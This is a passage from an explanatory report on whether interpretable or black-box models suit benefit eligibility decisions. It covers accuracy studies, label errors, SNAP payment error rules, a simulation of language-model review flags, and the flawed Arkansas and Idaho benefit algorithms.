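| Linear regression (ridge) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear regression (lasso) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
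| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best black-box model beat the best interpretable model by about 0.01 in overall accuracy on both problems. In education, the two tied on precision at 25%. In housing, XGBoost reached a precision at 25% of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the decision tree, the best interpretable model. At those rates, an agency that reviewed 2,500 flagged cases would find 2,125 correctly flagged cases with XGBoost and 1,950 with the decision tree.

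The 7-point gap in the housing data is uncertain. In the top 10% of houses, Bell and colleagues found precision of 0.95 for the best black-box model and 0.94 for the best interpretable one. They also report recall, the share of all expensive houses that appeared in the top 25%. The baseline's accuracy suggests that about a quarter of the houses were expensive. If so, precision and recall in the top 25% should be nearly equal, because both divide the number of expensive houses found by about the same total. But XGBoost's recall was 0.77 while its precision was 0.85, and the best interpretable model's recall was 0.74. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the real gap may be closer to 3 points than to 7.

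The choice of interpretable model mattered more than the choice between interpretable and black-box models. In education, the decision tree's precision was 19 points below that of logistic regression. An agency that had tried only the tree would have concluded that interpretable models are far less accurate. Bell and colleagues did not test additive models or optimized trees, the two types that Rudin recommends for noisy problems, so a stronger interpretable model might also have narrowed the gap in housing.

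To measure understanding, the researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for one study and 168 who worked in real estate for the other. Each participant saw one black-box model and one interpretable model. Their tasks included predicting the model's output for a particular student or house and naming the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Everyone saw a summary of which features were important. Depending on the model, they also saw a tree diagram, a formula, a SHAP chart or nothing more.

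Participants did about as well with the black-box models as with the interpretable ones, with no statistically significant difference in either task. They rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded them. In the education study, participants who said they were confused did worse at predicting the output, except when they had seen a black-box model with no SHAP chart.

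This result is evidence against the assumption that people will understand a model if they can see its structure. It doesn't show that black-box models are equally understandable, because a study of this size can miss moderate differences. The summary of important features also gave participants much of what they needed for the second task, even when the model was opaque. Some participants misread that task and named the feature that mattered most for the case in front of them, so the scores probably understate what they knew.

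Participants saw a random forest as the black-box model, not XGBoost. On the housing data, the random forest had the same precision at 25% as the decision tree, so the study didn't test people's understanding of the model responsible for the accuracy gap. Participants also didn't have to notice when a model was wrong, as a caseworker must. Neither dataset concerned benefits, and the participants had nothing at stake.

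### Results from more datasets, including jobseekers

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues compared interpretable and black-box models on 90 datasets, each with two possible outcomes. They strictly limited the interpretable models to at most seven endpoints in a tree, seven rules in a list or seven weights in a regression. The best black-box model beat the best interpretable one on about 69% of the datasets. The difference was small on most datasets but very large on a few, and on a few others the interpretable model performed much better.

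*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the study for managers, says that an interpretable model could replace a black box without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. The study's figures support only the weaker claim that black-box models were usually more accurate, but seldom by much.

The study also looked for properties of the data that predict the accuracy gap. Black-box models gained more where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and less where the data contained more noise. This agrees with the Rashomon argument, including its condition that the simple models must be flexible enough. An agency could measure these properties before buying anything, but they explain differences between datasets and can't guarantee the result on a new one.

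Some of the study's choices favored black-box models. The researchers chose the best model in each category by its performance on the test cases, and the black-box category had more candidates, so it had more chances to win by luck. They also left out additive models. But they didn't test boosted trees such as XGBoost, which had the highest accuracy on both of Bell and colleagues' problems, and they excluded datasets with missing entries, which are common in administrative records.

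Goethals and colleagues also recovered some of the lost accuracy by training a small interpretable model to reproduce a black-box model's predictions instead of the original outcomes. On datasets where black-box models had the advantage, this made the small model more accurate on average, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. An agency could then discard the black box and use only the small model. The objection that post-hoc explanations may misdescribe a model wouldn't apply, because the small model would itself make the decisions.

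The performance of newer interpretable models depends on the data. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and additive models built from small neural networks do particularly well when effects are non-linear. GOSDT, which finds optimal small decision trees, is very sensitive to imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Fraud is usually rare among benefit claims, so a method that predicts unemployment well could fail to predict fraud.

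The closest comparison to benefit administration uses German employment records. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 jobseekers. They trained models to predict how many days each person would remain unemployed, up to 24 months, from 80 facts about the person's background, work history and last job. The training data covered periods that began in 2010 and 2011, and the test data covered periods that began in 2015. This gap matters because an employment office has to wait for outcomes before it can learn from them, and the labor market may change in the meantime.

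The black-box model, CatBoost, combines many decision trees. It explained only 15% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.15). About 15% of cases lasted longer than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. If the office could give extra attention to 10% of jobseekers, CatBoost would still identify 28% of these long cases, compared with 10% for random selection. With capacity for 25% of jobseekers, it would identify 56%, compared with 25%.

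They then replaced CatBoost with a decision tree that uses at most four questions per person and fits on a single sheet of paper. R² fell by 5%, which apparently means 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, since they compare it with a simulated change of that size. That would be a third of CatBoost's explanatory power. But the share of high-risk jobseekers found fell by only 1% to 8%, depending on how many people the office could help. The office only needs to know who is near the top of the list, and a model can predict unemployment durations much less accurately without changing that group much.

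A later study of similar records supports the same conclusion. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) divided the available facts into five groups and added them to the model one at a time, starting with the most useful. Most of the gain came from records of people's earlier dealings with the employment agency. The other groups added little, which suggests that a simple rule about past unemployment would capture nearly all the useful information in the data. Interviews with jobseekers might add information that administrative records lack, but the study had no interview data.

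### What extra accuracy is worth

Suppose the employment office has money either for a better model or for more counselors. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compare the two using the prediction-access ratio. Let α be the share of people the office can screen, meaning look at more closely and support if needed. Let β be the share who are worst off, and let V be the fraction of the worst-off whom the office finds. The ratio is:

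PAR = [V(α + Δα, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, β, R²)]

The ratio divides the gain from screening more people with the same model by the gain from using a better model with the same number of screenings. A ratio of 2 means the extra screenings find twice as many additional people as the better model does. The office should then pay for more screenings unless they cost more than twice as much as the better model.

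If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that the fraction found is:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of people into a cutoff on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls below both the cutoff for the prediction and the cutoff for the true outcome, when prediction and outcome have a correlation of √R².

For an office that wants to find the worst-off 20%, can screen 20% and has a model with an R² of 0.25, the formula gives a V of about 44%. Raising screening capacity to 30% brings V to about 58%, a gain of 14 points. Raising R² to 0.35 instead brings V to about 49%, a gain of 5.5 points. The extra screenings add about 2.5 times as many points, so they are the better purchase unless they cost over 2.5 times as much as the improved model.

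Better prediction matters most when R² is very low or very high. At the low end, a small improvement replaces near-random selection with something useful. At the high end, a small improvement removes the last mistakes if the office can screen exactly as many people as need help. Between those extremes, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that, under the bell-curve assumptions, a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R². This holds for R² from 0.15 to 0.85 when capacity is no larger than the group in need. The German data don't follow bell curves, but capacity still generally had the larger effect with the model the researchers had trained.

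An agency could compensate for a simpler model's lower accuracy by screening more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues calculated how many more the office would have to screen for the small tree to find as many high-risk jobseekers as CatBoost. In CatBoost's results, when the office screened between 10% and 25% of jobseekers, each additional percentage point screened found nearly 2 percentage points more of the long-term unemployed. If a tree missed 4 points that CatBoost would have found, and improved at a similar rate, screening roughly another 2% of all jobseekers would make up the loss. The agency could then compare the cost of those screenings with the cost of running and explaining the complex model.

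The calculation assumes that screening someone who didn't need it does no harm. That is reasonable when screening leads to an offer of training, but not when it means a fraud investigation that may delay a claimant's payments. In the housing figures from Bell and colleagues, taken at face value, the black-box model got 2,125 hits from 2,500 reviews and wrongly picked 375 cases. To get as many hits at a precision of 0.78, the interpretable model would need at least 2,724 reviews, about 600 of them wrong. If these were fraud investigations, extra staff could make up for the missed hits, but only by investigating about 225 more innocent people.

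The value of accuracy also depends on how the agency defines success. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash program using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. When the goal was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, paying more households did far more good than collecting data on more of them, though it also cost about eight times as much per household. When the goal gave more weight to helping the very poorest, collecting more data was more valuable than paying more households in much of the simulation. The study tested the value of more data, not of a more complex model, but the same change of goal could alter how much an accuracy gap between models matters.

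### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the recorded outcome, or label, is true, which it often isn't in benefit administration. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe in *Bridging the Gap* how labels can stand in for something nobody measured. For example, an American health care algorithm used expected costs as a measure of need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. Even with perfect cost predictions, it could still have directed care to the wrong people.

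Past eligibility decisions also contain errors. The federal review of SNAP denials found that 17% of the decisions were inaccurate. A model that reproduced every decision in that review would score 100% against the agency's records while repeating all of the mistakes.

If label errors are random, they make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a model is right about a fraction a of claims, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. Its measured accuracy on a yes-or-no outcome is:

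a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When some test labels are wrong, a wrong prediction can match a wrong label and count as correct. With 10% of the labels wrong, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is truly 87% accurate scores 79.6%, so the real gap of 3 points shrinks to 2.4. An agency that sees a small difference between two models may therefore be underestimating it. This is a reason for caution about reports that interpretable models lose almost no accuracy.

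Systematic errors in past decisions can make the less accurate model score higher. Suppose an agency tests two models on 1,000 past claims. Fifty came from self-employed people who were entitled to benefits, but caseworkers refused them because they lacked ordinary pay stubs. A complex model has learned this pattern and refuses all 50. A short scoring table has no line for self-employment and approves them. On the other 950 claims, the caseworkers' decisions were correct, and each model makes 50 mistakes. Measured against the caseworkers' decisions, the complex model is 95% accurate and the scoring table 90%, but measured against what claimants were entitled to, those figures are reversed.

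| Model | Accuracy against the agency's records | Accuracy against true entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model | 95% | 90% |
| Short scoring table | 90% | 95% |

The complex model scores 5 points higher on the test because it is better at reproducing wrongful denials. The more flexible model isn't always better at this. A simple table could also reproduce them if it had a line for self-employment, and a complex model might have other inputs that help it approve eligible people. But neither the agency nor its vendor could tell from the test score whether a model was reproducing wrongful denials or approving the right people.

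Missing labels add to the problem for risk scores. An agency learns whether a claim contained an error only if somebody checks it. If staff have reviewed only the claims that an older system flagged, a new model is trained on that system's selections, and nobody knows how many errors it would miss among the other claims. The German study largely avoided this because the records showed how long each person stayed unemployed, whether or not a model had flagged them. But support programs may have shortened some people's unemployment, which can distort a model's estimates, as in the earlier employment-office example.

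Choosing what to predict can matter more than choosing between a simple and a complex model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on American tax audits, which fell disproportionately on people with low incomes even though people with high incomes misreported more of what they owed. Predicting the amount misreported, rather than the probability of misreporting, spread the audits much more equitably without any explicit fairness rule. A benefits agency could similarly predict how much money is at stake in a claim rather than whether it contains any error. If the agency also counted underpayments, some reviews would go to claimants who are owed money.

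Typing errors can lower accuracy further once a system is in use, and they are more likely on longer forms. If each entry has a 1% chance of an error, the figure Rudin uses, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. Where staff type in the facts by hand, a model that needs more entries could lose a small advantage it showed in a test on clean data.

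Labels can be checked against evidence that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions. In Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, for example, researchers compared a child-welfare risk score with a children's hospital's injury records. For benefits, experienced reviewers could decide a random sample of past claims again from the original documents, without seeing the earlier result or either model's output. Scoring both models against those decisions would reveal a reversal like the one in the self-employment example. It would be less useful for differences as small as those between Bell and colleagues' best models, because with 1,000 claims and two models that disagree about 10% of them, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is about 2 percentage points.

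## How could a readable system catch a wrongful denial?

An interpretable model that is slightly less accurate than a black box can still leave fewer claimants wrongly denied benefits if people use its explanations to find and reverse its mistakes. For that to happen, the error has to show in the explanation, someone with the power to act on it has to read the explanation and recognize the error, and the agency has to correct the decision.

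Ruth will get her food assistance only if all five steps succeed. Her letter has to state the $6,500 monthly income the agency used, and she has to open the letter and read as far as that figure. She will know at once that it is wrong. She then has to appeal in time or reach a caseworker who can reopen her file, and the agency has to enter the right amount and pay her. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, agencies would correct only about a third of wrongful denials (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

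A readable model helps mainly with showing the error, and perhaps with recognizing it. It doesn't give a caseworker more time or authority.

### Which errors can an explanation reveal?

Errors in the data are the easiest to catch if the explanation lists the values the agency used, because the claimant usually knows the correct ones. A completed scoring table lists these values, but an agency could also list the inputs to a black-box model. The readable system's advantage here therefore comes more from having few inputs and disclosing them than from the model's structure.

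A wrongly coded rule is harder to spot. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, found one in "Do I Qualify?", a website where Pennsylvanians can check before applying whether they are likely to get benefits. In one test family, the parents earned $39,000 a year between them and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The family's SNAP income limit was $41,200. Pennsylvania doesn't count the earnings of a schoolchild of 17 or younger who lives with a parent, so the family qualified, but the website counted the son's $5,000 and rejected them.

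Suppose the website had shown that it compared a household income of $44,000 with a limit of $41,200. Both figures would have been true, and the parents would have had no reason to object unless they had heard of the exclusion. Escher and Banovic point out that people use such a website because they don't know the rules, so it is unrealistic to expect them to notice when it applies one incorrectly. A benefits lawyer or a caseworker at a charity might see the mistake immediately.

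An agency can also correctly program a policy that is itself unlawful, and Arizona is a probable example. Until the state changed its policy, it apparently refused SNAP to applicants who couldn't document who lived with them, even when it had no reason to doubt their word. Some applicants said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), the state now requires proof only when an applicant's account is questionable, in line with federal requirements. Under the old policy, the agency could have accurately explained a refusal by saying that the applicant hadn't supplied the proof, and most readers would have taken that as the applicant's own failure. A caseworker who knew the federal rule would probably still have had to follow the state's policy.

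A prediction can be poor even when the facts are correct and the rules were followed. Suppose a scoring table gives a jobseeker a 10% risk of long-term unemployment, so she gets no training place, and a year later she is still out of work. If the table is well calibrated, this will happen to one in ten people with her score, so neither she nor her counselor can tell from her case alone whether the model is bad. The counselor might know something the table omits, such as that the only large employer in town is about to close. An expert who reads the whole model might also notice an implausible weight, as developers did with the model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Otherwise, the agency needs outcomes for many people to judge whether the model predicts well.

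Missing information is the hardest error to see because an explanation can list only what the system contains. The Pennsylvania website had no question about whether a child was in foster care, although foster children automatically qualify for free school meals. It rejected 16 test families that had foster children and incomes over the limit. A complete printout of their answers wouldn't have shown that a question about foster care was missing.

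Far more refusals happen because proof never arrives. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East's study of about ten years of one state's records. The state refused 35% of new SNAP applications because the household hadn't completed the process, almost as many as it approved. Some of those households may not have been eligible, so 35% isn't the rate of wrongful denial. But people with no earnings lost benefits for procedural reasons just as often when their eligibility came up for renewal, and most of them probably still qualified. The agency could truthfully tell them by letter that a document was missing, but the explanation would help only if they could get the document and someone at the agency would accept it.

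### The chain in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the people who read the explanations. A black-box model makes 800 wrongful denials a year. Half are visible, which means the explanation contains enough for a suitable reader to find the error. People act on a quarter of the visible errors, and the agency corrects 80% of those. A less accurate but readable model makes 900 wrongful denials a year, and 80% of them are visible. The agency again corrects 80% of the errors that people act on.

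| | Black box | Readable model, people act on half | Readable model, people act on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Visible | 400 | 720 | 720 |
| Acted on | 100 | 360 | 180 |
| Corrected | 80 | 288 | 144 |
| Left uncorrected | 720 | 612 | 756 |

If people act on half of the visible errors, the readable model leaves 108 fewer claimants wrongly refused than the black box, despite starting with 100 more mistakes. If they act on only a quarter, it leaves 36 more. In general:

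wrongful denials left = N × (1 − v × a × c)

Here N is the number of wrongful denials at the start, v is the share that are visible, a is the share of visible errors that people act on, and c is the share of those that the agency corrects. If a black box leaves 720 wrongful denials, the readable model leaves the same number when a is about 31%.

That comparison assumes that people act on a larger share of visible errors under the readable model than under the black box. If the share is the same under both, it must be at least 39% for the readable model to match the black box, and at 39% both leave 675 wrongful denials. The case for readability therefore depends on how often people act on the errors they can see, and only experiments with real readers can show whether that share is closer to a half or a quarter. In this example, raising it from a quarter to a half under the readable model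 spares 144 claimants, more than the 100 wrongful denials that the more accurate black box avoids at the outset.

The calculation understates the harm from both models because it includes the readers' corrections but not their mistakes. A caseworker who overrides a correct approval adds a wrongful denial. The calculation also leaves out the harm done before a correction, such as when a claimant goes without the money for the four months it takes to win her appeal.

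### An audit that needs no complaint

Some checks find errors without relying on anyone to read a letter. Escher and Banovic tested the Pennsylvania website in September 2019 by comparing its answers with the law. The state had refused their request for the source code, which made the site a black box even though it presumably ran on written rules.

Researchers built 68,983 test households from census survey records for Pennsylvania and used other surveys to estimate the few facts the census lacked, such as a household's savings. A script entered each household into the website and recorded the answers. One researcher, with degrees in law and computer science, translated five benefits' eligibility rules, which were spread over hundreds of pages, into separate code. The team then looked for households for which the website and the coded rules gave different results.

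The website told all 68,983 households that they didn't qualify for subsidized child care, but 3,198 did even on the strictest reading of the rules. For SNAP, the website accepted 21,071 households, all of which were also eligible under the translated rules. Even a deliberately narrow version of the rules accepted 21,568, so the website wrongly turned away at least 497 households and made no SNAP errors in claimants' favor. For school meals, it also made errors in claimants' favor. It told a family of five with an income of $828,500 that they could get free or reduced-price meals, for which the income limit was $55,815.

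To find the cause of an error, the researchers looked for what the wrongly rejected households had in common and then changed one fact. When they set the 16-year-old's income to zero, the website accepted his family. Counterfactual explanations use the same reasoning, but here it helped because the person using it knew the law. The researchers only needed to be able to submit as many cases as they liked, so the model didn't have to be readable. Access to the code would have let an auditor check more thoroughly by inspecting each rule line by line.

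This kind of audit can correct many cases with one decision. Suppose 300 of the black box's 800 wrongful denials came from a single miscoded rule. If the agency fixed that rule after an audit, 500 wrongful denials would remain even if no claimant appealed. That is fewer than the readable model leaves in the better of its two scenarios. The audit requires a few officials to act once, while the other approach relies on hundreds of claimants appealing separately.

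The method works only for rules with a single correct reading, such as an income limit, and only if they are translated accurately into code. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a program that the legislature had ended the month before the test, so anyone who coded the manual without checking the statutes would have got it wrong. Similarly, an auditor who copied an unlawful rule from an agency's manual would find that the software applied it perfectly. The test households also had clean data, so the audit couldn't have found a misread pay stub like Ruth's. The website only gives advice, and Escher and Banovic didn't measure how many real families gave up after a wrong answer and how many applied anyway.

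### What the SNAP payment error rate counts

The federal government runs a much larger check of SNAP, but the result that costs states money concerns wrong payments, not wrongful denials. Corinth writes the payment error rate as:

R = Σ f(Bᵢ) / Σ Bᵢ

Bᵢ is the amount that household i received, and f(Bᵢ) is the error in that amount, or zero if the error falls within the $58 tolerance for eligible households.

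In a hypothetical case, ten eligible households should each get $400 a month. The agency pays nine of them correctly and gives the tenth $480, so the rate is 80/4,080, or about 2%. If the agency wrongly refuses the tenth household, the rate falls to zero, just as it would if the agency paid that household the right amount. Not every wrongful refusal lowers the rate, however. Refusing one of the other nine would raise it slightly, to 80/3,680, or 2.2%. Overpaying a household by $50 also lowers the rate compared with paying the exact amount, because the extra $50 doesn't count as an error but adds to the total in the denominator.

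The payment error rate also leaves out late decisions, faulty notices and fraud, according to APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, notes that a state that refused every applicant would have no payment errors.

Starting in October 2027, the 2025 law will require states with payment error rates of 6% or more to pay part of their benefit costs. A state with a rate from 6% to just under 8% will pay 5%, one from 8% to just under 10% will pay 10%, and one at 10% or more will pay 15%. For the first year, a state can use its rate for fiscal year 2025 or 2026, whichever is lower. After that, its share will depend on its rate three years earlier. CBPP expects the law to shift roughly $9 billion in costs to the states in fiscal year 2028, including about $1.9 billion to California.

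States with rates of 13.33% or more get a temporary delay. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe about $100 million that it would have avoided, at least for the first year, if its rate had stayed at or above 13.33%. Congress may still change the timetable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026), the bill the committee approved would postpone cost-sharing by a year and raise the top share to 20% starting in fiscal year 2031. The version the House passed would not change the schedule.

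The rate is also a noisy basis for such large sums. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers examined 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that a typical state's 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle payment bands are 2 points wide. Based on its 2023 figures, Montana would have had a 52% chance of paying 5% of its benefit costs and a 48% chance of paying nothing.

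The separate error rate for denials, terminations and suspensions rose from 23% in fiscal year 2016 to 44.5% in 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. In 2024 it was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table. The rate includes faulty notices and comes from a sample of denials, terminations and suspensions, not of eligible people. FRAC is therefore wrong to infer from a rate above 50% that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants.

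FRAC is more persuasive on incentives. In 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for well-run programs, including those for low error rates on denials. A state with a worse-than-average record on denials has to write a corrective action plan, while a state with a high payment error rate may soon owe hundreds of millions of dollars. The review of denials also misses some wrongful ones. Reviewers would treat a denial as correct if the applicant didn't complete the required interview, even if she couldn't get through on the telephone.

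### Risk scores or specific flags?

States that want to avoid the new charges can have an experienced reviewer check a case before the agency pays any benefits. They don't have enough staff to check every case, so they need a way to direct the reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation from November, compared two methods. A risk score can identify which cases are likely to contain an error, but not what the error is. The other method uses a language model to read the case file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage entry that doesn't match the pay stub, along with the information needed to check it.

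The simulation used federal records of SNAP cases in which auditors had already identified the errors. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model, built with the black-box method XGBoost, on cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and applied it to cases from 2024. No language model read any files. The simulation generated the AI flags at random from the errors that the auditors had recorded, on the assumption that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. The remaining assumptions concern the reviewers:

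| | Check prompted by a risk score | Check prompted by an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | A whole part of the file, such as earned income | One named discrepancy |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

Labor costs $40 an hour, of which the federal government pays a quarter. The calculation leaves out the cost of building either system.

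In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (states and Washington, D.C.) started with payment error rates of 6% or more. Reviews based on AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, reviews based on risk scores alone brought 25 below, and reviews combining the two brought 26 below. In the combined approach, reviewers check all flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk. Where both risk scores alone and the combined approach brought the rate below 6%, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median.

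The sevenfold difference follows largely from what the simulation assumes about reviewers and flags, as a rough calculation shows. A flag takes 5 minutes to check and leads to a correction 64% of the time (80% × 80%), so each correction takes about 8 minutes. If a third of the parts that reviewers search because of a risk score contain an error, and reviewers fix it half the time, each correction takes 60 minutes. Nobody has yet measured how well such flags work on real SNAP files.

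Chohlas-Wood varied most of the assumptions, and the combination remained more efficient in most jurisdictions. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, the median ratio falls from 7 to 2.8. If they take 5 minutes each instead of 10, it falls to 3.5, and the study's own benchmark suggests that 10 minutes is too long. In one state, experienced caseworkers at the agency took less than 5 minutes to check earned and unearned income together, a job that takes 20 minutes in the simulation. At that pace the ratio would be below 2, unless flag checks also became faster or the quick searches missed more errors.

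The simulation assumed throughout that 80% of flags are right. If only 40% were, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags to find each real error, which should take about as much reviewer time as doubling the time per flag. When Chohlas-Wood tested a doubled time per flag, the ratio fell to 4.2.

Even when a simulated risk score identified every case that contained an error, reviews based on it cost three times as much as the combination, because reviewers still had to search for the mistake. For this task, a specific claim that a reviewer can verify may therefore help more than a more accurate or more readable prediction. A reviewer can compare a wage entry with a pay stub without understanding how the language model noticed the mismatch. A flag that Ruth's pay stub covered two weeks would have solved her problem, though the model that misread the stub might make the same mistake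 when looking for discrepancies.

The flags can't reveal information that left no trace in the file. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could detect data-entry mistakes, arithmetic errors and misapplied policies, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. In California, flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, the detectable errors ran out before the rate reached the target, and only the broader searches reached it. Flags alone were enough in 14 to all 27 of the jurisdictions, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

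Chohlas-Wood warns that the simulation doesn't show whether these tools would reduce wrongful denials or help more eligible people get SNAP. Its data cover only eligible households that were already receiving benefits, so it couldn't show either. Wrong flags might delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for more documents, and a household that failed to answer such a request could lose its benefits without adding to the payment error rate. An agency could test the tools by running them on denied cases that federal reviewers had already examined and counting how many of the inaccurate decisions the tools flagged.

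## How were wrongful denials found in real eligibility systems?

Arkansas's home-care algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, Idaho set disability budgets with a spreadsheet, and Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on a single arithmetic division. A person could follow each of these calculations, but that wasn't enough for the errors to be caught quickly. They lasted for months or years, and it usually took a lawsuit to end them.

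### Arkansas: software that didn't follow its own method

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people received from Arkansas's Medicaid program. That January, the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) switched to a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to *Court Ordered Information*, a web page a judge ordered DHS to publish. A nurse still interviewed each claimant, but software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into categories, much as a flowchart would, and each category had an assigned number of hours. On a few questions, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 could reduce some claimants' care by dozens of hours a month.

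The state defended the change as more objective than the nurses' judgment. *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), an account by Ethel Jacobs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports that 47% of participants lost hours and that Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, describes how Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32 although his condition hadn't changed. Claimants noticed the cuts at once but couldn't find out the reason for them. The nurses didn't know either and blamed the computer.

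Jacobs and Ledgerwood sued in federal court. At the trial in October 2016, their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the researcher who had led the design of the method, whether he could work out a claimant's category from her assessment. Fries looked at Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore Jacobs's hours.

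The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and had also miscoded cerebral palsy. These problems reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). Fries later told the state that the diabetes omission alone had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, but he disputed that it was an error because New York used the same version.

The lawsuit made the algorithm public, but reading it wouldn't have been enough to find these faults, because the software departed from the method the state believed it was using. An expert had to compare the software's answer with the answer the method should have given, and a single case was enough to show the difference. Escher and Banovic's audit in Pennsylvania made the same kind of comparison but needed more than one case. The department could have recalculated a few dozen assessments by hand before the launch.

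Appeals had not revealed the problem. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds with help from Legal Aid. A claimant could tell a hearing officer that she needed more care, but she could not have known that the vendor had installed the wrong version.

The federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. Seven claimants filed a separate case in state court in January 2017, alleging that the method had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the court barred the method statewide because the department hadn't properly told the public about the change when it adopted the rule, a reason unrelated to the software faults.

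Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The replacement was technically simpler than the old algorithm, but it found 30% of participants ineligible for any care, and for many of them the cuts took effect before they could appeal. The claimants' lawyers say in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Arkansas settled the resulting lawsuit for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

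### Idaho: a scoring table built on bad data

Of these systems, Idaho's was the closest to the scoring tables that researchers recommend. It set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Assessors working for a contractor recorded how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. Software then began with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in K.W. v. Armstrong describes the calculation for one claimant, K.C. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

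These amounts came from a learned, interpretable model rather than from rules written by officials. A state employee had used statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, the claimants' lawyer, Eppink (2023), told a US Senate committee that some people's budgets fell by more than 30% when the state revised the formulas. He wrote to ask how the state had calculated the budgets, and its lawyers answered that the method was a "trade secret". Thirteen people sued in 2012, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to hand over the system. It was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells.

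Eppink questioned the employee who had devised the formulas and several of the department's managers, but none of them could explain why the revision had cut some budgets so severely. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but it couldn't show whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to subtract for someone's age. To judge that, the claimants needed the data behind the model, and they paid three experts more than $40,000 to analyze it.

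The experts' work exposed the main error. The department had begun with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in its systems. One record contained a budget of $24 million. The department eventually loaded 998 records, but the software could use only 733 of them, or 21% of the original set. Nobody checked at the time why it had rejected the rest. One region was also substantially underrepresented.

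The department replied that 733 records were a statistically sufficient sample. The judge accepted that this might be true, but reasoned that so many known errors were evidence of unknown ones and of a lack of quality control. He ruled in March 2016 that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, in violation of the Constitution.

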